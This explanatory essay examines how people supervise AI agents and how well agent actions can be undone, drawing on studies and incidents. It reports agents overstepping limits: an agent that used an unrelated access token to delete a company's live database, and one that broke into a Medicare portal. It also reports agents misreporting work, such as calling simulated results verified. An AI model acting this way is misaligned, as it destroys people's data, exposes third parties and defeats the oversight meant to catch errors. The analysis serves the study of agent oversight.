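Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, so the percentages are only a rough comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may help explain why the flowchart did badly. An agent can misread a price while following a sensible plan, and a flowchart makes the plan easier to see than the error.

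The third study compared the original display with an improved one that marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong.

Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) with the old display to 37 (77.1%) with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two additional correct judgements came from accepting correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the old display to 4.8 with the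 new one. All these differences are uncertain with so few people, and the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero.

The green ticks may help explain the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks reassured people. The new display made the agent's claims easier to look up but was much less helpful for spotting what the agent hadn't done. Participants could check a price on a screenshot, for example, but struggled to judge whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough to find a better source.

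These reviewers were under some time pressure, since the researchers asked them to finish each answer in about five minutes. But many redid the task in their own browser, and several said they would not make such an effort in everyday life. The agent in the final study ran on GPT-5, a model from 2025. Newer agents should make fewer mistakes, although rare mistakes are harder to find.

### How rarity lowers detection

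In a visual search experiment, people look for a particular kind of object in a series of pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how many of the pictures contained the object. Observers missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

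Searchers might miss rare objects because they become worse at telling the objects from their surroundings, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. They found a large shift towards demanding more evidence and no reliable change in the ability to tell objects from their surroundings. The shift is partly sensible, because after hundreds of pictures with nothing in them, an ambiguous shape is probably nothing.

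Mind wandering also contributes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people searches in which the target appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This explanation is hard to reconcile with an unchanged ability to tell objects apart, but it fits the complacent driver well. Drivers in experiments also miss road hazards more often when the hazards are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

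Removing the time limit doesn't seem to solve the problem. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without time limits, although they caution that experiments with tight limits may also use simpler pictures.

As with the stop signs, people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, but fewer errors may still get through. On Wolfe and colleagues' figures, a searcher who looks at 1,000 pictures will miss 35 objects if there are 500 to find (7%), and three if there are ten (30%).

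The danger may be greater for extremely rare errors. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer has to look for many kinds of defect, and each kind is rarer than defects in general.

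### From visual search to code review

None of these experiments used code, and even in visual search the effect sometimes disappears. Two years after the original study, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and let half of them press a key to change their previous answer (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). People without this option missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. People with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many people had evidently noticed the tool just after pressing the usual key for "absent".

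Such slips should matter less in slower work. Participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* likewise reports no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, but suggests that the task may have been too easy.

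Other medical evidence points the opposite way. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in that session. This is probably the most relevant result for software, because the radiologists were experts doing their actual jobs on images that stayed in front of them.

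The size of the effect is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The effect was also stronger when searchers were told after every picture whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate the effect in code review.

Code review is more like medical screening, while the driver's task is more like older experiments on vigilance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that those experiments used brief signals that a person could miss by looking away, whereas a screening image stays until the reader moves on. In both screening and code review, the person decides when to stop looking, and the usual answer is that nothing is wrong.

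But a searcher knows roughly what a tool looks like, while a silent defect has no characteristic appearance. For example, "at or before" can be correct in one function and wrong in another. Reviewers can therefore miss defects even when they are common, as happened in *Looks Fine to Me*. Rare defects would be even harder to find, because reviewers would be quicker to dismiss a doubt or let their minds wander. It seems reasonable to expect some such effect in code review, but the percentages from visual search can't be applied to it. They may be a better guide to approval prompts, where a person repeatedly answers the same short question and the answer is nearly always yes.

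### Tests, second reviewers and second looks

Software teams have several defences that a lone driver lacks. The most powerful is automated testing, which can expose defects that would otherwise go unnoticed. Once someone has written a test with a charge and an equal refund, the test will catch that mistake every time, however rare it becomes.

Somebody still has to think of the right test, though, and most participants who missed a defect never thought of one that would have revealed it. Incomplete tests can even do harm by making people feel safe. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", despite the warning that the checks were incomplete. People can ask the agent to write more tests, but an agent that has misunderstood the rule about refunds may repeat the mistake in its tests.

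Many developers also don't report using these defences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey in which 38% said they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing an agent's code, 21% on a second developer and 12% on another AI tool. People could give several answers, so these groups may overlap. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, a separate difficulty from the amount of code.

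A second reviewer helps most if the first one missed the error by chance. If two reviewers each fix 39% of silent defects and their misses are independent, together they would fix 63%. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* distinguishes random misses from those that recur because the target itself is hard to see. The large differences between tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that misses of silent defects are often the recurring kind. If only one person in twelve fixes the timetable defect, two independent reviewers will both miss it 84% of the time. Someone with different knowledge, such as a colleague who schedules classes, could help more than another programmer with the same habits.

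Having two people search together doesn't reliably stop them from missing rare targets either. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies for this problem, known as the low-prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

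The second reviewer could be another AI agent. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people reading code on a screen are poorly placed to catch an agent's errors. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and involve a person only when it is uncertain or the change is risky. An agent doesn't get bored, so its attention wouldn't decline when errors are rare. But the paper proposes this without testing it experimentally, and two agents built on similar models might well overlook the same errors.

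Evidence from real projects is less favourable to agents as reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. These rates cover suggestions of every kind and don't measure how many defects either group missed. Developers may also ignore good suggestions from an AI.

The same study found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when an AI had written the code. They seem to look at such code repeatedly, though the extra rounds could also mean that it had more problems to discuss. People look at the code again after the team has accepted it, when a colleague edits the function or a customer complains about a missing refund. A driver has no such second chance after a collision, but finding a defect late helps only if the team can still repair the damage.

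## Undo, checkpoints and effects that cannot be reversed

A programmer who finds a faulty function a week after accepting it can often restore the old version in seconds. If people could reverse everything an agent does, poor supervision would waste some work but do little lasting harm. How much they can reverse depends on the kind of action the agent took and how soon somebody noticed the mistake.

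### Four classes of action

People often change their minds while an agent is working for them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) asked in *Revisable by Design* what determines how well an agent can adapt to this. Their answer also applies to mistakes, because in both cases the agent has already done something that conflicts with what the user wants.

They distinguish the agent's own context, meaning the text it has gathered and produced so far, from the world outside it. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point. Whether anyone can restore the world depends on the action, and they sort actions into four classes:

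- **Idempotent** actions leave the world unchanged. Examples are reading a file, querying a database and fetching a web page.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. An agent can delete a file that it has just created.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
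- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much. Examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

Programmers usually call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that definition, even though it can do harm. Zhai and colleagues use the word only for actions that change nothing, so "read-only" would be a clearer name.

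Suppose a user asks an agent to organise a training day on "5/3", meaning 5 March, and the agent reads this as 3 May. It uses six tools, one for each step:

| Step | Class | What the user can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the team's calendars | Idempotent | Nothing to undo |
| Search for venues | Idempotent | Nothing to undo |
| Write a programme in a shared document | Reversible | Restore the previous version |
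| Book a room | Compensable | Cancel for a £50 fee |
| Email invitations to 30 people | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Pay a trainer a non-refundable fee | Irreversible | Hope that the trainer can change the date |

A user who spots the wrong date before the agent books the room loses a few minutes. One who spots it after the last step has to apologise and loses £50, and possibly the trainer's whole fee. A correction email doesn't fully undo the mistake, since some of the 30 people may already have bought train tickets.

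Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools

Here ρ is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. It is a convenient warning sign because a developer can calculate it before the agent starts. But it counts tools rather than uses, so an agent that books one room after 200 searches can have the same ratio as one that sends 200 emails. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions that can't be undone without some loss. That holds only if compensable and irreversible tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as they do of its toolset. In a hundred-step version of the training-day task, at least half the steps would have to be bookings, emails or payments, but most would probably be searches.

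The paper's main result is that when a past action conflicts with what the user now wants, how fully it can be corrected depends on the type of action. Undoing an idempotent action takes no work, and undoing a reversible one takes only the work of running its inverse. A compensable action leaves a loss that no algorithm can remove once the agent has acted. After a conflicting irreversible action, no algorithm can give the user everything they asked for.

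The proof follows directly from the definitions. If a hotel let people cancel at no cost and with no trace, booking a room would count as reversible. The result adds little to what we know about agents, but it is a useful reminder of where improvement can come from. A more capable model might read the date correctly, but it can't unsend an email that has arrived. Designers can reduce the harm by adding a cancellation function to a tool, or by having the agent leave irreversible steps until last, when the user has had the most time to notice a mistake.

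How reversible an action is also depends on circumstances that the tool's name doesn't reveal. Deleting a file is reversible only if a copy exists. A hotel may cancel a booking for free until a week before the stay, for a fee until the day before, and not at all after that. The supervisor's time budget can therefore extend beyond the agent's action until the last acceptable way of undoing it expires, which may be weeks later.

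Zhai and colleagues also tested how much work an agent needs to discard when it changes course. Under their rule, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, compensates for what followed, and continues from there. They compared this with undoing everything and starting again, running each method 144 times with DeepSeek-V3. Their rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, against 11.41 for a full restart. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5 and gave the two methods similar marks, 3.07 and 3.17.

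However, the rule did not save computing, because the models processed about 137,000 tokens per run with it, compared with 117,000 with a full restart. The tools were also simulated, so the results don't cover cases where a real hotel refuses a refund.

### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved state that a user can return to. Claude Code saves one each time the user sends a prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic's documentation clearly describes the feature's limits.

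The checkpoint covers changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands, the typed instructions that tell an operating system to move files, delete them or run programs. The user can rewind to undo a bad edit to a function, but rewinding won't restore a folder that Claude deleted with a shell command.

Rewinding also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, the helper agents to which Claude can assign part of a job. It normally misses changes that the user or another session makes to other files, and it skips links to files stored elsewhere. Claude Code keeps saved copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints and, by default, deletes a session's copies about 30 days after saving the last one.

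The feature is therefore most reliable for the mildest mistakes. It can undo a bad edit to a tracked file, but it doesn't track changes made by commands and scripts, which seem to have caused the mass deletions in which developers lost thousands of files or a whole home directory.

Anthropic tells users to keep using version control as well. Version control software such as Git stores a lasting history of every version the programmer chooses to save, and can restore a saved file no matter what deleted it. But Git normally keeps that history in a folder next to the files, so a command that deletes the whole project deletes the history too, unless there is a copy on another machine. Companies also rarely keep customer records in Git, so those records need separate backups. A user who believes the agent's changes can be undone may be relying on a safeguard that covers only some of them.

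Restoring the conversation can cause a new mistake. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the user then rewinds to a point before the payment. The money is still gone, but the agent's context no longer includes the payment, so the agent may pay again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that agents restored by current frameworks can repeat payments and other actions in this way.

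Ordinary software usually prevents duplicate payments by attaching a unique key to each request. The payment service ignores a second request with the same key. Wang and colleagues point out that this may fail with agents, because the model writes the request again each time. If the second version differs slightly from the first, the keys may not match and the service may treat it as a new payment.

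### Compensation in outside services

Restoring a checkpoint on the user's computer cannot reverse a change to an airline booking or a transfer of money to somebody else's account. To reverse these, software needs a compensating transaction, a second transaction that offsets the first.

Zhai and colleagues liken their scheme to the saga, a database pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long job into short transactions and pairs each one with another that compensates for it. For example, if the software books a flight and a hotel for a trip but cannot book a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

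A saga is weaker than the all-or-nothing transaction that protects a database migration, because other people can see and react to the unfinished job. While the software was looking for a car, the airline had one seat fewer to sell and may have turned another traveller away. Cancelling the booking puts the seat back on sale but doesn't bring that traveller back.

Compensation also depends on other people's cooperation. A user can restore a file without asking anyone, but a hotel decides whether to accept a cancellation and what to charge for it. If a booking service lets an agent make reservations but not cancel them, the user may have to cancel by phone. A compensating action can also fail. If the agent cancels the hotel but then cannot cancel the flight, the traveller has a flight and nowhere to stay.

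To undo an agent's actions, the user first needs to know what they were. A user can't cancel a half-completed purchase if neither they nor the agent has a record of it. According to Wang and colleagues, agent frameworks often don't record which effects an agent has already had on outside services. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next, found more attention to storing and retrieving information than to recovering from errors. It calls rollback "the rarest capability". The survey covers research rather than commercial products, some of which may do better.

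### Finding the error in time

Undo is useful only after somebody has found the error. A programmer can at any time take a minute to fix the function that ignored refunds when it added up members' charges, but the consequences become harder to repair the longer the error goes unnoticed. If a club notices after six months, it has overcharged members all that time and has to work out whom to repay. The club can compensate members for most of that harm, but a member who left over a wrong bill may not return.

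Undo helps only with errors that a team finds while it can still reverse them. If the team finds only four in ten errors in that time, and all the errors are equally harmful, then even instant, effortless undo prevents only 40% of the harm.

Wang and colleagues took 95 failed runs from two public collections, in which teams of AI agents answered questions or wrote programs, and traced each failure back to the earliest fault that led to it. In the 88 runs from the larger collection, Who&When, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, which would be step 9 of a 50-step run. The median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run, so the agents often did most of their work after the mistake but before the failure became visible.

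| Finding | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
| A response removed the error completely | 0 |
| Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough | 35 |

In 19 runs, an agent explicitly acknowledged the contrary evidence and continued anyway. One agent responsible for checking results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

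Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs, or 37%. In another 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the description of the task or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the training-day task, for example, if the user returns the agent to the moment before it booked the room, the wrong date is still in its plan, and it may book the wrong day again.

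In the 35 runs, restoring the session alone would have been enough. A human supervisor could rescue more, because someone who knows what went wrong can also correct the plan. No people took part in any of the runs, so the study cannot show how many more a supervisor would have rescued.

Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards would have detected each error and been able to act on it. A separate AI judge that read the neglected evidence met both conditions in 70 runs, human review in 31, and checkpoints in one, presumably because a checkpoint saves a state without checking it for errors.

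Claude, a language model, made all of these judgements. It annotated every run according to a written protocol, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators. Its judgements of where the errors began can be partly checked, because people had already marked the decisive mistake in each Who&When run. Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases and earlier in 37 of the 88 runs. Some difference is reasonable, since an early false assumption may only lead to a decisive mistake later. The figure of 35 cannot be checked in this way, because it is a judgement about what would have happened, and nobody tested it by restoring the agents and running them again.

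The sample also leaves out successful runs, including runs where an agent corrected its own mistake. It has no runs where an agent changed a shared or outside system, so it can't show how often restoring the agent would fail to undo a sent email or a payment.

Wang and colleagues describe one run from elsewhere that had an effect that restoring the agent's own state would not have undone. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The account kept the wrong name, although an administrator could have changed it back in seconds.

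### How often agents do something irreversible

The only large estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 998,481 tool calls by agents running on the company's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Claude classified the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

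This seems reassuringly small, but agents make many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a run of 100 would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

So slightly more than half of such runs would include an irreversible action.

The calls are almost certainly not independent. An agent that emails one customer is likely to email others, while an agent that tidies up code may never email anybody. Suppose that every run has 100 calls, and that one run in 50 includes 40 emails to customers while the other 49 include no irreversible actions. The overall share of irreversible calls is still 0.8%, but only 2% of runs contain one. If the irreversible calls were instead spread as widely as possible, 80% of runs would contain exactly one. With 100-call runs, the share containing at least one could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%. Anthropic couldn't link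 the calls into sessions, so the true share can't be determined from its data.

The 0.8% is also a rough figure. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so long coding runs with hundreds of file edits count for more than short jobs, and software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. An agent that answers customers' complaints could have a far higher share of irreversible actions. Some of the calls may have been tests in which no real customer received anything. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, an email to a customer, would be compensable under Zhai and colleagues' scheme. The classifier had little information about customers' wider systems, so it would often have been unable to determine whether a deleted file had a backup.

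An action can be irreversible and still harmless. Most emails that an agent sends, for example, are presumably ones the user wanted. If one irreversible call in a hundred were a mistake, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be eight such mistakes in every 100,000 calls overall. Reversible actions can also do lasting damage before anyone reverses them. A shop can correct a wrong price in seconds, but it may already have sold a hundred televisions at a tenth of their value.

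### The PocketOS deletion

A case from April 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an action is reversible, even for the people it affects. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database.

*AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (AI Incident Database, 2026) gives the fullest description of how the agent got access, relying partly on a post by PocketOS founder Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. To do so, it searched the code and found an access token, which works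 like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions.

The volume held the live data. The agent deleted it in nine seconds with a single request, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent's instructions reportedly told it never to run destructive commands without the user's approval, but Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

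Some people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Railway published its version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Abdelwahab, one of its engineers. He writes that Railway did offer tokens with narrower permissions, contrary to the report in the AI Incident Database, but that the one the agent used had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process made it too easy to create a token with more access than the work needed.

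Railway already had an undo for this kind of deletion. When a person deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data, and the person could cancel the deletion in that time. When a program, such as an agent, sent the same instruction directly, Railway deleted the volume at once and, as far as anyone at PocketOS could tell, irreversibly.

The ordinary backups didn't help at first because, according to Crane's account, copied on Readwise, Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared with it. The newest copy he could recover was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could retrieve anything newer. PocketOS restored the old copy and began to rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some rental companies couldn't find the records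 of customers who had arrived to collect their cars.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab also writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". Several accounts written before the announcement describe a recovery that would take weeks.

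Railway's explanation of the backups also differs from Crane's. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" on the website, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups for every customer at another location in case a data centre fails. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. Railway has an interest in giving a reassuring account, but Crane, who had publicly criticised the company, also confirmed the recovery.

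Railway could therefore repair a deletion that had seemed irreversible to Crane. The repair could not undo all the harm, since the rental companies had spent up to three days without their current records. PocketOS was also lucky that Railway held a usable copy, because Crane's own precautions would have left him with data from January.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to instructions from programs, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. Zhai and colleagues recommend this kind of change. It makes the same mistake much less damaging without requiring a better model or a more watchful user. The delay suits live databases because people quickly notice when one is deleted, and Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes. But if an agent deleted an archive that nobody opened until the annual audit, the 48 hours would pass before anyone noticed.

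### Actions that only read

Zhai and colleagues classify reading a file or querying a database as an action with nothing to undo, because it changes nothing. That works when an agent reads its user's own files, but reading somebody else's may disclose information that the owner wanted to keep private, and disclosure can't be undone. The owner of a leaked password can compensate by choosing a new one, but a patient can't replace a leaked medical history.

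In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency but failed. Early on 19 June, it found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without a password.

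OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or login details. If that is right, the harm was small, but the finding comes from OpenAI's own review, and the government was still investigating when it announced the breach.

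Only some of these effects could be undone. Anyone with access to the server could delete the test file, and Services Australia could repair the weakness that let the agent in. But it could not make the internal files private again. It could ask OpenAI to delete any copies, but would have to take the company's word that none remained.

The breach also went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia four weeks after that, on 10 September, and staff there didn't see the message until the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health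 portal* (2026).

Nobody appears to have been approving this agent's steps, so the case is poor evidence of how well an ordinary user would have supervised it. It is better evidence of how long a disclosure can stay hidden, because copying a file doesn't stop a company from serving its customers, as losing its database would. By the time Services Australia read OpenAI's email and could start to respond, the contents of its files had been outside its control for 12 weeks.

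## How supervision changes as users come to trust an agent

Many ordinary users' agents, like the agent in the Medicare breach, act without anyone approving each step. This change in supervision is easier to measure in software than in cars, because a user who trusts a coding agent can deliberately switch on auto-approve, while a driver's attention drifts unintentionally. But the setting shows only that the user has stopped approving each step, and some of these users may still be watching the screen.

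### What experienced users do differently

In a usage study from February 2026, Anthropic compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Of these two changes, only the greater use of auto-approve resembles the decay in supervision that researchers describe in drivers.

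Other figures in the study suggest that people become less involved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. On Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses its models, humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

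None of these comparisons follows a fixed group of outside users as their trust grows. The auto-approve and interruption figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged around five a day for about five months. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people changing a setting they had never liked. The API figures compare tasks rather than people, and approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of steps.

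Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it do more. Its model, Claude, also made many of the judgements, including how complex a task was and whether a person was involved. Anthropic checked these by hand and found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper limits. The auto-approve and interruption rates probably depend less on Claude's judgement, since software can count those events.

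Independent evidence comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with approval prompts over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but found that the requests were all similar, and said "after that, I stopped caring". The percentages are probably underestimates, because people may not notice that they have stopped paying attention.

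### Giving up or becoming selective

As users come to trust the agent, they may stop checking its work and interrupt only when something goes visibly wrong or takes too long. Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that users stop approving everything and instead choose when to intervene.

If experienced users are giving up on supervision, they should miss a larger share of all the agent's errors, including serious ones, and many of their interruptions should come after the damage has begun. If they are becoming selective about what they check, they should miss more trivial errors but no more of the serious ones, and tend to interrupt before risky steps.

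The usage data can't show whether staff became less vigilant, because they record interventions but not the errors that people missed. The number of interventions is roughly the number of errors multiplied by the share that people catch, plus interventions made for other reasons. Interventions fell by 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. If Claude's errors also fell by 39%, Anthropic's staff may have been as vigilant as before. If the errors didn't fall, the staff were probably missing more of them. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favours the first explanation. But Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and a session can look successful even if it ends with a defect nobody noticed.

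The rise in interruptions is ambiguous too. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt, so some interruptions may just replace refusals. Experienced users may also give Claude longer jobs. With hypothetical turns of 10 actions for new users and 30 for experienced users, new users who interrupt 5% of turns would interrupt once per 200 actions, and experienced users who interrupt 9% would interrupt once per 333.

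People also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as reactions to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. Only the first group is likely to contain many caught errors, and some of those users may just have been adding a detail.

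A better test would plant known errors in the work of new and experienced users and count how many each group caught. Until then, the survey by Salerno and colleagues is the best guide, and it suggests that users watch risky work more closely but also that many leave agents largely unmonitored. In their sample, 70.1% said they supervised more closely when the work was important or risky, and 76.6% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Yet 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" about a case where they had three hours to deliver some code.

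Selective supervision also works only if people can tell which actions are risky. The cleanup that deleted a developer's live files looked like routine work, so a supervisor who paid attention only to unusual commands might well have let it through.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts. The company links this to approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve actions again and again stop paying close attention to them. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

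But a 93% approval rate is not in itself evidence of inattention, because most of what an agent asks to do is presumably fine. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user should refuse 20, a perfectly careful user will approve 98% of them. A user who refuses every fiftieth request without reading any of them will also approve 98%, but will on average catch fewer than one of the 20 bad requests.

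In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an approval rate of 97%. This needn't mean that users had become more careless, since the models and the users had both changed in the meantime. The same article reports that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign that people click through prompts by reflex. But some of the gap would exist even if people read everything, because a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a command to run the tests.

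A planted dangerous request measures attention much more directly. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

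This result is the most direct evidence that attention to an agent declines within a session, but the size of the decline is uncertain. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster all along. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they couldn't lose their own files. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to show that prompts work badly.

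The low rate at which testers caught dangerous commands at the start matters more than the later decline. If about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on, fatigue from that session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some may have brought the habit of approving commands from their ordinary work. The prompt told these testers when to pay attention, but most approved the command anyway.

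Approval prompts in real work are often harder to judge than the ones in the experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on auto-approve. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command, on a single line. A user may read the whole prompt and still not know what the command will do.

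Many users turn off the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some have saved rules that let Claude run any Python script, which in practice allows almost anything. Unlike a driver's carelessness, which can end from one day to the next, a saved rule stays in effect until someone remembers to remove it.

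### Knowledge of the system being changed

A supervisor who has let an agent change a program for weeks without reading the changes may no longer know how the program works. This problem lasts longer than a lapse in attention, which can recover after a coffee break.

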